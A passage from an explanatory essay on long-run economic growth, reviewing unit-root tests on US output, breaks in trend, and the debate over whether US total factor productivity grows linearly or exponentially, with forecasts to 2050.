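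The ordinary statistical tables don't apply here, because a line fitted to a random walk follows some of its wandering, and the estimate of ρ usually comes out below 1 even when the true value is 1. To reject a random walk at the 10% level, the test statistic has to be below about −3.1, rather than the −1.3 in the ordinary tables. With such a strict threshold, the test often fails to reject a random walk even when the series is slowly returning to its trend. Nelson and Plosser's result was therefore compatible with a random walk but did not establish one.

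Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, estimated a model of each type on the same quarterly data for US gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) per person from 1948 to 1988. Both models fitted well but imply very different recoveries. The table shows their forecasts following a shock that leaves output 10% lower after one year.

| Years after the shock | Gap below the old line, trend-stationary model | Gap below the old line, unit-root model |
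|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | about 0 | 10% |

In the trend-stationary model, output has to grow by a little over 4% a year for four years to make up this much lost output, whereas in the unit-root model growth returns to its 1.9% average.

Rudebusch then checked whether the Dickey–Fuller test could distinguish between the two models. He generated 10,000 artificial histories from each model and ran the test on every one. The statistic for the real data was −2.98. Of the histories with permanent shocks, 15% gave a value that low or lower, and of the trend-stationary histories, 22% gave a value that high or higher. The real result was therefore unremarkable under either model, so the test could not distinguish between them.

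Estimates of ρ are also biased downwards in samples of this size, which makes shocks appear to fade too fast. With 160 observations and a true value of 0.95, Rudebusch's average estimate was 0.90. After he corrected for the bias, the trend-stationary model implied a slower recovery, with a gap of almost 3% left after five years in the example above, but the test still could not distinguish between the models.

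Christiano and Eichenbaum argue in *Unit Roots in Real GNP* that the two types of series differ only in whether a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and that no finite set of data can reveal much about that. They ask in the subtitle whether economists know the answer and whether they care, and they reply "No, and maybe not." Rudebusch's example shows why a forecaster might still care, since forecasts from his two models differ by 9% of output after only five years.

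### Breaks at known and unknown dates

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that two exceptional events had distorted the results of earlier tests. Suppose output follows a straight line, falls by 20% in one year, and afterwards always returns to a second line parallel to the first. If a test fits a single line through the whole period, output stays on one side of that line for many years at a time. These long deviations look like shocks that do not fade, so the test fails to reject a random walk. Perron showed that this problem would remain even with unlimited data.

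He therefore allowed for a one-time change at a date fixed in advance. For Nelson and Plosser's annual series, this was a drop in level after the crash of 1929. After including this drop, he rejected a random walk in 11 of the 14 series. For quarterly output after the war, he allowed the trend to become less steep after the oil price shock of 1973, and again rejected a random walk. On his account, ordinary recessions are temporary, and only the events of 1929 and 1973 had lasting effects.

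As Perron acknowledged, this conclusion holds only if the crash and the slowdown are treated as outside events rather than unusually large draws from the process that produces ordinary shocks. That assumption is hard to justify in a forecast, because removing the two largest lasting shocks from the noise makes the economy look steadier, while the next 50 years may bring another one. The first break may also not have been fully permanent, since in Jones's longer series output per person in 1987 was only about 5% below the trend line from before the crash.

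In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that Perron had chosen his break dates, 1929 and 1973, after seeing what happened to the economy in those years. They instead searched for the date that gave the strongest evidence against a random walk, then worked out how strong that evidence would have to be, given the search.

A test at one date, at the 5% level, gives a false alarm one time in 20. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data and so tend to agree, which lowers this rate. Cushman (2016), in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, calculates that ten tests with correlations of 0.8 would still give at least one false alarm 16% of the time. A researcher who tests many dates and reports only the date with the strongest result therefore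 needs a stricter threshold.

Jones's paper illustrates how searching the data for a break date raises the threshold for significance. He looked for the date between 1896 and 1970 at which a change in average US growth best fitted the data, and found 1933, the bottom of the Depression. Growth was 1.6 percentage points higher afterwards, and the test statistic was 2.14. If he had picked 1933 without looking at the data, 2.07 would have been enough for significance at the lenient 15% level, but because he searched, he needed 6.17. A rise of 1.6 points sounds enormous, but a search of a series with no break might easily find a change with equally strong statistical support.

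With the stricter thresholds, Zivot and Andrews found less evidence against a random walk than Perron had for many of the series. Cushman's table of earlier results shows that Zivot and Andrews reversed Perron's finding for post-war output, using the same years and the same type of break. Other researchers later allowed for two unknown breaks and found more evidence against a random walk than Zivot and Andrews had, but less than Perron had.

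Brief disturbances can also mislead these tests. Nelson and Murray (1997), in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*, considered outliers that change output for only one period. Such outliers reliably made the tests reject a true random walk and detect permanent shifts in the trend that had not happened. A long American series includes wartime mobilisation and demobilisation, so this is a serious objection to break dates from the first half of the twentieth century.

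### Longer series and the recession of 2008

One way to try to settle the dispute is to use older data. *Further Investigation of the Uncertain Unit Root in GNP* reports that post-war data give no clear answer, but that annual figures from 1869 to 1986 reject a random walk and do not reject a fixed trend. *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* also defends the use of long series and criticises economists for repeating that the data are uninformative.

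The success of Jones's 1929 forecast is also modest evidence that output returned towards its trend line after the Depression and the war. If all shocks were permanent, those of 1930–1946 had the 7.8% standard deviation that Müller and Watson report for the first half of the century, and later ones had their post-war size, the typical forecast error by 1987 would be about 36%. A forecast would then come within 5% only about one time in nine, even if the economist in 1929 had known the true average growth rate. The evidence is weaker than these odds suggest, because the United States is the best-known example of steady growth and the same exercise fails badly for Japan.

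The question became practical in early 2009, when the incoming Obama administration forecast a strong recovery from the financial crisis. The economist Greg Mankiw doubted the forecast because output might have a unit root, in which case much of the loss would be permanent. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that the shocks behind this recession were temporary. Mankiw's doubts proved justified, as output had not returned to its old trend by 2013, which Cushman notes in an account of the argument.

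The recession also changed the test results. One method in Cushman's survey rejected a random walk using nearly six decades of quarterly data to 2005, but no longer rejected it when the data ran to 2009.

Cushman counted 33 published test results for post-war output, of which 12 rejected a random walk at the 5% level. All but one of those rejections used standard thresholds rather than ones simulated to suit the data. He then ran 42 tests on data ending just before the recession. After correcting for the number of tests and their tendency to reject too often, he could not reject a random walk at the 5% level.

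Models with permanent shocks also forecast better, particularly for recoveries from seven post-war recessions. The most successful one allowed for both permanent and temporary shocks. These results don't prove that output never has a trend line to return to, because a random walk could forecast better than a trend-stationary model even if output had a broken trend. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest level of output, so it adapts when the trend has moved, while a trend-stationary forecast returns to a line that may be out of date.

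### Wars, depression and policy as causes

US output per person grew slightly faster after the Second World War than before the Depression. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) puts growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, it slowed from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970. He describes a constant trend as only a reasonable first approximation.

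In their 1995 paper *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and Steady State Growth*, Dan Ben-David and David Papell looked for breaks in the trend of output per person in 16 countries, using up to 130 years of data and estimating the break dates from the data. Most of the breaks came with a world war or the Depression. Typically, output per person had grown steadily for decades, then fell suddenly, and afterwards grew at about twice its old rate. The faster growth often continued for decades after output per person had passed the level the old trend would have reached. A return to the old trend can't explain this, because growth in a trend-stationary economy falls back to its old rate once output is back on trend.

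The large differences between countries offer some evidence about the cause. The next table gives figures from Jones's 1995 paper. The middle column compares average growth in output per person in 1950–1987 with growth in 1900–1929, and the last column gives the trend in the growth rate from 1950 to 1988.

| Country | Rise in average growth, percentage points | Change in growth per decade after 1950, percentage points |
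|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.0 | −1.8 |
| Austria | 3.0 | −1.1 |
| Germany | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Italy | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Australia | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Sweden | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Canada | 0.6 | +0.2 |

US growth was only 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929. A worldwide acceleration in technology should have raised American growth too, since American firms could use the new techniques as easily as anyone. The largest rises were in countries badly damaged by the Second World War. Jones suggests that machines and buildings were so scarce there that each new one added a great deal to output, and that Marshall Plan aid helped to pay for them. Growth should then have slowed as the shortage eased, and it did in Japan, Germany, Austria and Italy.

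Rebuilding does not explain all of the faster growth. Australia's growth rose by 1.8 points without comparable destruction, and many countries kept growing quickly after they had passed their old trend. They may have been adopting techniques that American firms already used, which would raise growth for decades without any change in the pace of invention. Freer trade probably made this easier. Imports of technology, trade policy, investment and rebuilding all changed after 1945, so a break date from that period can't show how much each contributed.

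The American breaks are no easier to attribute to technology. The crash of 1929 did not destroy engineering knowledge, and neither does a rise in oil prices, although it may make some machines too expensive to run. Slower growth in output per person after 1973 could reflect slower invention, but the date alone is poor evidence for that. The post-war productivity figures show the slowdown in more detail.

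### More research without faster growth

In a 1995 paper, Jones used the steady American trend to test theories in which policy or research effort permanently changes the growth rate. By the late twentieth century, many of the supposed causes of faster growth had increased. The average American adult over 25 had 9.3 years of education in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Trade had become freer in many rich countries, and investment in equipment had risen as a share of output. If each of these changes permanently raised the growth rate, it should have increased, but in the rich countries after 1950 it was flat or falling.

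Jones first tested theories in which a permanently higher investment rate produces permanently faster growth. Across a group of rich countries, he estimated that raising investment by one percentage point of output increased growth by 0.8 points in the first year. The effect on growth was negligible after about six years, and output settled about 1% higher. Each increase in the investment rate therefore raises growth only temporarily, though a country whose rate keeps rising can grow faster for decades.

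The research-based theories failed more clearly. Their central equation is

growth rate of A = δ × L,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive they are. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. With δ constant, a fivefold increase in L should multiply growth by five, say from 2% a year to 10%. TFP growth showed no upward trend in the United States, France, Germany or Japan.

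Researchers in one country use ideas from others, so the comparison arguably should be worldwide. Jones replied that this would not help the theory, because the number of researchers had risen steeply in all four countries. Some other force could have lowered δ by just enough to cancel the increase, but he thought this explanation too convenient.

His alternative was to let the difficulty of further progress rise with the level of technology:

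growth rate of A = δ × L / A^(1 − φ), with φ below 1.

Here a higher A makes the next percentage gain harder, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. If that number grows at rate n, then in the long run the denominator has to grow at the same rate as L. This gives

growth rate of A = n / (1 − φ).

If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology advances by 2% a year. In Kremer's equation for early history, φ equals 1, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. A growing population then makes growth accelerate without limit, which is inconsistent with the post-war data.

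Jones's equation gives reason to doubt that the steady trend will continue. American research staff grew by roughly 4% a year between 1950 and the late 1980s, much faster than the population. Research staff can't outgrow the population forever, so if growth in output per person has depended on this increase, it could slow when the increase ends. But if machines can do research, as Davidson argues they might, n (the growth rate of research effort) could instead rise far above population growth.

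The evidence for constant growth is also less precise than the straight line suggests. Jones's 95% range for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. This easily excludes the rise of 7 or 8 points that the simple theory predicts from a fivefold increase in research, but growth could have doubled, from 1.8% to 3.6%, without the test detecting it. His estimate of the trend in the growth rate is almost zero, but the upper end of its range is 0.28 points a decade, which would add up to 3 points between 1880 and 1987.

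The range depends on whether output has a unit root. The calculation assumes that growth rates in different years are independent, as they are in a random walk. If output instead returned to a fixed trend line and typically strayed from it by 6%, the range would shrink to about 0.6 points either side of the estimate. An economist who is sure that there is a trend line can therefore be fairly sure that growth has not accelerated much, but the tests don't justify being sure that the line exists.

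### How wide the forecasts are

Given this uncertainty, some forecasters allow for both models instead of choosing one. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) use data from 1900 to 2017 to forecast output per person for 113 countries over the next 50 and 100 years. In their model, each country's output is a common world path plus the country's own deviation from it. The growth rate of the common path can drift. The deviations fade, but so slowly that in most countries they would take between 78 and 502 years to shrink by half. In a century of data, such slow fading is practically impossible to distinguish from a random walk.

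An annual series contains little long-run information. Müller and colleagues first remove all movements shorter than about 14 years, because booms and recessions are weak evidence about growth over a century. For a country with 118 annual observations, this leaves 17 numbers. Two describe the level and slope of a straight line, so any evidence of acceleration, slowdown or breaks has to come from the other 15.

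Forecasting many countries together gives narrower ranges than forecasting each one alone, but Müller and colleagues still describe the uncertainty after 100 years as very wide. Economists use these projections for up to 300 years ahead to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. *The Social Cost of Carbon* describes in an appendix how they censored the model's raw results, whose most extreme values were very far apart.

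Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical method based on past variation, and found much more uncertainty with both than climate change studies usually assume. Their median forecast for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the distribution is roughly normal, the 90% range runs from 0.3% to 3.9% a year. Over 90 years, the lower rate would make the average person about 1.3 times as rich, the median rate 6.5 times, and the higher rate more than 30 times.

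Those figures are averages over the whole period, so the range includes some paths on which growth changes a lot. Growth would average 3.9% if it rose evenly from 2% in 2010 to 5.8% in 2100, and 0.3% if it fell evenly from 2% to −1.4%, with output per person shrinking by the end of the century.

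## US total factor productivity since 1890: exponential or linear

American output per person has grown at a nearly constant percentage rate, partly because workers have had more and more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out the machines' contribution, grew by about 2.5% a year just after the Second World War but only about 1% a year six decades later. Most economists call this a slowdown and look for its causes. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argued that there is nothing to explain, because TFP has risen by the same amount every year.

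### A constant amount each year

If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it rises by 0.0245 a year after that in the data Philippon mainly uses, which the economists Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat compiled for 23 countries. In another data set, which covers only private business, it rises by 0.0276 a year. The table uses a round 0.025.

| Year | TFP | TFP growth that year | Output per hour | Growth of output per hour |
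|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 1967 | 1.5 | 1.7% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.7 | 1.4% |

After 40 years TFP has doubled, so the same yearly gain is half as large in percentage terms.

Even when TFP grows linearly, output per hour curves upward, because as TFP rises firms add machines until one more would no longer pay for itself. If capital earns 30% of income and its cost stays constant, output per hour is proportional to TFP raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. It therefore gains more in each successive 20-year period, although its percentage growth rate falls. In the family of curves from linear to hyperbolic growth, B is −1 for TFP and about −0.7 for output per hour.

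Philippon's simplest test uses the data from 1947 to 1983 to forecast TFP from 1984 to 2019. A straight line and an exponential fit the first period about equally well. In rounded figures, TFP rises from 1 in 1947 to 1.9 in 1983. Exponential growth would multiply it by 1.9 again over the next 36 years, reaching 3.61 in 2019. Linear growth would add another 0.9, reaching 2.8, and actual TFP stayed close to the linear forecast. Philippon got the same result for output per hour.

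A single split of the data could favor one model by chance, so in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) forecast TFP from each successive year, updating the trend as new data came in. The typical ten-year forecast error was 4.7% of average TFP for the linear model and 6.4% for the exponential one. At 20 years, the errors were 6.9% and 11.2%.

He also checked how often the linear model would outperform by chance if growth were really exponential. He simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years each, with growth averaging 1.36% a year and a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points. The linear model did better in about a quarter of them, but by more than 1.5 percentage points in only 98, or 2%. In all 98, growth happened to be slower in the second half.

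This last detail limits what the test can show. The linear model beats the exponential one by a wide margin whenever percentage growth has slowed, whatever the reason. On the rounded figures, growth averaged 1.8% a year before 1983 and 1.1% afterwards. Random variation around a constant rate would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time, so a constant rate describes the post-war years poorly. But an exponential whose rate dropped around 1973, as Perron assumed for output, could explain the same forecast errors.

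### Letting the trend drift

Jones and colleagues give the exponential a better chance by allowing its growth rate to change. They use TFP from 1890 to 2022, leave out 1942–1946, and set the level in 1890 to 1. In their linear model,

this year's TFP = last year's TFP + b + a shock,

and in their exponential model,

this year's TFP = last year's TFP × (1 + g) × e^(a shock).

The yearly gain b and the growth rate g each follow a random walk.

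Nobody can observe b or g directly, so Jones and colleagues estimate them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy data. Each year the filter predicts TFP from the previous level and trend, compares the prediction with the actual figure, and moves the estimated trend by a fraction of the error. The fraction is larger when the trend tends to vary more relative to the yearly noise. Their estimates imply that the fraction settles at about 7% in the linear model and roughly 3% in the exponential one. After a lasting change in the true trend, the estimate takes about ten years to move halfway to the new value in the linear model and more than 20 in the exponential one.

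The estimated gain b is about 0.02 a year until the 1930s, rises to about 0.07 by 1950, and then fluctuates around that value. The estimated growth rate g starts near 1.5%, rises to about 2%, and has drifted down since the 1970s.

Jones and colleagues then forecast TFP ten years ahead from each year, using the trend estimated from data up to that year. They simulate many futures from each model to estimate the probability density it assigns to each possible outcome. A model's score is the logarithm of the density at the actual outcome. Suppose both forecasts have a standard deviation of 10%, and the linear forecast is off by 5% while the exponential one is off by 15%. The linear model then scores (1.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 1 point higher.

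They add up these differences over time to get the linear model's total lead, D. With a prior probability of only 10% for the linear model, its weight is

0.1·e^(0.25D) / (0.1·e^(0.25D) + 0.9).

The usual Bayesian formula uses D instead of 0.25D. Jones and colleagues scale D down because the usual formula assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, and because noisy data can easily produce a lead of 3 points, which it would convert to odds of 20 to 1. With their adjustment, the linear model needs a lead of about 9 points to reach a weight of one half and about 21 to reach 95%.

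Data up to 1960 don't settle whether TFP growth was exponential or linear. TFP grew too slowly before the First World War for the two curves to separate much, and the step up in growth around 1930 then made them harder to tell apart. The weight on the linear model stays near its starting value of 10% until about the 1970s. It then rises close to 100%, dips briefly in the 2000s, and is close to 100% again by 2022.

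### How strong the result is

The final weight probably overstates the evidence because the forecasts overlap. Ten-year forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 share nine years, so they tend to be wrong together, and only about a dozen separate decades fit between 1900 and 2022. Multiplying D by 0.1 instead of 0.25 would roughly allow for this. A lead that gives the linear model a weight of 95% in the original calculation would then give it just under 50%, or nearly 90% if the two models had started with even odds. The data favour the linear model, but near-certainty depends partly on the choice of 0.25.

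Scores of this kind also depend on how well each model fits the size of the noise, not just the shape of the curve. The standard deviation of American TFP growth was 4.9 percentage points before the Second World War and has been 1.5 since. The linear model accounts for much of this fall, because a shock of a given size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. The exponential model assumes that percentage shocks stay the same size, so its score falls when they shrink. *Report likelihood ratios* criticised *Additive Growth* for not reporting likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to the data. Likelihoods are useful here only if the comparison also allows for changes in the noise.

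Jones and colleagues allowed for them by letting the size of the shocks change three times in each model, and the linear model still did better. They also compared the central forecasts alone, ignoring the probabilities around them. The typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the linear model and 0.40 for the exponential one, on the scale where TFP was 1 in 1890. The linear model did better even when they allowed it one break and the exponential model two. This result is the best evidence against the suggestion that adding a drop in the growth rate around 1973 would be enough to fix the exponential model.

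Still, the forecasts mainly show that the percentage growth rate has kept falling, and they are weaker evidence about compounding than they seem. In 1987, TFP on the rounded figures stands at 2, and the linear forecast for 1997 is 2.25. An exponential forecast gives 2.31 if it uses the average growth rate of the previous 20 years, 1.44%, but about 2.27 if it uses the current rate of 1.25%. Most of the exponential model's extra error therefore comes from using an outdated growth rate, and only about a quarter comes from compounding over the next ten years.

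Jones and colleagues accept that they can reject an exponential but not every weaker upward curve. A curve halfway between an exponential and a straight line, with B at −0.5, that rises from 1 in 1947 to 2.8 in 2019 would stay within about 6% of the straight line between those points. An exponential between them would differ from the line by up to 12%.

Professional forecasts are even weaker evidence. Jones and colleagues find that the ten-year productivity forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which begin in 1992, closely match the linear model. The linear model was also more accurate than the forecasters, especially between 2010 and 2020. But at 1% growth, an exponential path is only half a percent above a linear one after ten years. The forecasters seem to have expected modest growth, but their forecasts are little help in determining whether they expected it to be linear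 or exponential.

### Evidence from other countries

Philippon compared the two models for all 23 countries and found that the exponential model's ten-year errors were on average 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's, depending on the period and on how quickly the trend adjusted. Jones and colleagues repeated this range in their February 2026 draft, but most of the country results in the draft's appendix fall outside it. The exponential model's errors are more than 60% larger in 17 countries, 24% to 58% larger in five, and smaller only in Greece, although the draft's text names Ireland as the exception.

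These 23 countries are not independent tests. Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting foreign techniques, and they slow down as they run out of techniques to copy. Their percentage growth would fall even if the most advanced technology were improving exponentially. In Taiwan, Philippon's most striking case, TFP rose from 0.2 in 1955 to 1 in 2017 in nearly equal yearly steps, so growth fell from about 6.5% a year to 1.3%. One would also expect this slowdown in a country that was catching up. In China, where TFP growth picked up around 1980 and again between 2000 and 2010, the comparison between linear and exponential growth was ambiguous.

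Jones and colleagues narrowed their claim in the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in July 2026. In the February draft, they reported strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the July abstract, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive". They say only that the international data are consistent with the linear model and not with the exponential one.

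### The break around 1930

Neither model predicted the largest change in the American series. When Jones and colleagues ran both models on data from before the 1930s break, the forecasts for the 1950s were far too low. A formal test in Philippon's papers dates the break to 1933, although he says it could have come any time from the late 1920s to the start of the war. By his figures, growth jumped from about 1% a year to 3.3%.

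The date falls in the middle of the Great Depression, but mass unemployment does not necessarily lower TFP, because TFP compares output with the hours people actually worked. Philippon follows economic historians in attributing the gain to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, several decades after their invention. By the 1930s, factories had much more electric power, and engineers were still improving the machines and engines that used it.

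The break weakens the case for linear growth over the whole period since 1890, because it gives the linear model four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), while a plain exponential has two. The evidence for linear growth is therefore strongest after the break, where a single slope has fit the data for about 90 years.

Philippon also looked for earlier breaks. He had no British TFP series before 1890, so he used GDP per person raised to the power two-thirds, which tracks TFP only if hours worked per person and capital's share of income stay constant. He found breaks around 1650 and 1830, close to some of the dates other economists have proposed for England. His 2023 version uses British figures up to 1930 and American ones afterwards, with the 1930 level set to 1. It implies the following growth rates.

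| Period | Yearly gain | Growth at the start | Growth at the end | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Percentage growth falls within each period, but its average rate more than doubles from one period to the next. Over four centuries, the series therefore bends upward on a logarithmic scale, even though each piece is linear. The change of country exaggerates the last increase in the yearly gain, which is ninefold in the combined series but only a little more than threefold in the American data alone.

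Philippon proposed a model of this history in which TFP grows linearly most of the time, but each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting a new era. A new era resets the yearly gain to a random percentage of TFP's level at that point. Suppose each era lasts 100 years and begins with growth of 2% a year. TFP then triples in every era, so as long as new eras keep arriving, it grows exponentially over many centuries, at an average of 1.1% a year.

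In *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford found the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the account of the breaks incomplete. Estimates show very long-run output growing faster than exponentially, so the breaks ought to become larger or more frequent. In Philippon's model, breaks have a constant probability, and their size is not explained. Crawford also asked why computers had not produced a break, and whether the next one was late.

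Crawford is right that the model doesn't explain the breaks, but three breaks are too few to show that they are getting larger or closer together. Growth at the start of each era rose from 0.35% to 0.9% and then to about 4%, but three random draws would come out in increasing order one time in six.

### More researchers for the same gain

Philippon's critics and supporters also disagree about how research affects growth. In many theories, growth is exponential because each invention makes further inventions proportionally easier. Philippon doubts that this happens often. A better microscope may lead to new medicines, but growth is exponential only if those medicines in turn help people build better microscopes.

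Philippon uses electricity to illustrate the difference between exponential and linear growth. Suppose the break in US TFP growth had come in 1910 instead of 1930. With exponential growth, 20 extra years at 3.3% instead of 1% would make TFP 58% higher today and output per hour about twice as high. With linear growth, TFP would be only 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher. Philippon finds the doubling wildly implausible. His objection rests on intuition, though, and a defender of exponential growth could reply that getting electricity 20 years earlier might well have brought forward much of what followed.

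The number of researchers causes trouble for both sides. In Charles Jones's equation, TFP's growth rate is δL/A^(1 − φ), where A is TFP, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Multiplying by A gives the yearly gain:

yearly gain = δ × L × A^φ.

If φ is 0 and L is constant, growth is linear. Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. But the number of American researchers rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, while TFP, on the rounded figures, rose by a factor of 1.9. For the yearly gain to stay constant, A^φ had to fall to a fifth of its value, which requires φ to be about −2.5. A value near zero is possible only if effective research effort hardly grew. Jones and colleagues argue that formal research spending captures only part of the activity that leads to innovation, and that estimates of φ from such data are unstable.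 *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate equations of this kind, from simple regressions to Bayesian methods, and applies them to cases that include TFP.

The best-known defence of the exponential benchmark is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 article by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by research effort. It has fallen steeply in many fields, so growth can remain exponential only if research effort keeps increasing. In their most famous example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the 1970s, but maintaining that rate now takes about 18 times as much research effort. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 18.

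Alexey Guzey and co-authors replied in 2021 that this result depends on measuring progress in percentages. They instead counted the transistors added per researcher each year, which had increased a great deal. Doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies both the number of transistors and the yearly addition by about a million. If research effort rises 18-fold over that time, each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per year as before. Both calculations are correct, and neither unit is obviously the right one, since nobody needs chips to improve by a constant number of transistors.

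Changing the unit matters less for TFP, because research productivity declines by either measure. With five times as many researchers and a constant yearly gain, the gain per researcher falls by a factor of five. Percentage growth per researcher falls by a factor of about nine, because the growth rate has also nearly halved. Philippon accepts that linear growth does not solve the puzzle.

In Charles Jones's theory, TFP growth would settle at a constant percentage if research effort kept growing at a steady rate. If TFP instead keeps gaining the same amount each year, its growth rate will keep falling towards zero, even with the same growth in research effort.

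### What the TFP series leaves out

Because TFP is a remainder, its shape depends on which inputs economists subtract from output growth. RAND divides growth in output per hour into better-quality labour, more capital per worker, and TFP. Philippon's main series does not subtract labour quality, so its TFP includes the effects of education.

When Philippon removed education from the private-business data, the productivity gains were no longer quite constant. His estimates imply that they shrank from about 0.026 a year in the late 1940s to 0.016 by 2019, although the decline is not statistically significant. With education included, the gains show no trend. This makes the straight line less reassuring as a forecast, because Americans spent far longer in school in 2000 than in 1900 and can't add as many years again in every century. Philippon acknowledges that if gains in schooling end, growth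 could be slower than his model predicts.

Philippon also found that a different version of TFP, which excludes education and treats technology as multiplying the effectiveness of labour alone, was about as close to linear. In the long run, living standards rise by ever larger amounts if his main series is linear, but eventually by a constant amount if the other version is linear and education stops improving. He saw no clear statistical reason to prefer either version, and chose his main series partly because it was easier to use.

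Errors in measuring output could also hide exponential growth, if statisticians miss more of the benefits of new goods and services than they used to. For TFP to have kept growing at 2.5% a year since 1947, official figures would have to understate growth by about 1.6 percentage points a year now, and by almost nothing in the 1940s. Correcting for a smaller, slowly growing error could still turn the measured line into one of the weaker curves that the tests cannot reject.

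### Forecasts to 2050

The next table starts from the linear trend in 2024, when TFP on the rounded scale is about 2.9. It shows 2050 levels as multiples of 2024 levels, assuming that investment keeps up with TFP. The last row shows what would happen if a new break in 2035 raised growth to 3.3%, as Philippon estimates the 1930s break did.

| Assumption | TFP in 2050 | Output per hour in 2050 | TFP growth in 2050 |
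|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.7% |
| Exponential at the current trend rate, 0.85% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 0.85% |
| Exponential at the post-war average, 1.36% | 1.42 | 1.66 | 1.36% |
| Linear, with a new break in 2035 | 1.64 | 2.0 | 2.2% |

If a linear and an exponential forecast both start from the current growth rate, they differ by only 2% in TFP and 3% in output per hour by 2050. Whether the forecaster expects growth to return to its post-war average makes a much bigger difference. The Dallas Fed's baseline, which has output per person rising by 63%, is close to the third row.

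The latest figures don't show whether TFP is growing linearly or exponentially. The linear trend implies growth of about 0.85% in 2025, compared with the post-war average of 1.36%. *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026) reports Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates of TFP growth in private nonfarm business of 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Growth typically varies by more than a percentage point from year to year, so both estimates are compatible with either rate.

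Philippon's forecast runs from 2020 to 2060 and holds population constant. The linear model predicts that GDP will grow to 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a two-standard-error range of 1.42 to 1.76. The exponential model predicts a multiple of about 2, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6. Philippon regards the narrower range as an advantage of the linear model, but that range leaves out the possibility of a new break. He estimates the chance of a break at 0.5% to 1% a year, which implies an 18% to 33% chance of at least one by 2060. The range is therefore much too narrow for a forecast of actual GDP.

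That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on three breaks in about 470 years. If breaks arrive at random, a 90% range for their yearly probability is about 0.17% to 1.65%, which puts the chance of at least one between 2024 and 2050 at 4% to 35%. A break is also possible under the exponential model, whose growth rate jumped in the 1930s. Philippon writes that exponential growth in services is hard to imagine without "a true AI revolution", but a TFP series that ends in 2022 can't show whether one is coming.

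A new break could also go unrecognised for a long time. After the break of the 1930s, the filtered estimate of the yearly gain did not reach its new level until about 1950. Philippon estimates that a forecaster with good data would not have recognised the British break of 1830 until about 1850.

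## The US productivity surge of 1995–2004: how soon the change could be seen

Modern quarterly statistics should reveal a change in growth sooner than the sparse records of nineteenth-century Britain. The United States provides a test, because growth in output per hour sped up there in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later. Archives preserve the data and forecasts economists had each year, so we can check how quickly they noticed.

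The surge is clear in today's figures. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew by 2.9% a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5% from 1973 to 1996, 2.9% over the next ten years, and 1.6% over the 15 years to 2022. After the ten fast years, output per hour was about 15% higher than it would have been with 1.5% growth. TFP followed a similar pattern, growing by 2% a year from 1996 to 2004, compared with 0.6% in the two decades before and 0.4% in the 15 years after, according to *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Matthes and Seitelman, 2020). Growth during the surge was no faster than in the 1950s and 1960s, so the question at the time was whether the old rate had returned for good.

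### What forecasters expected each year

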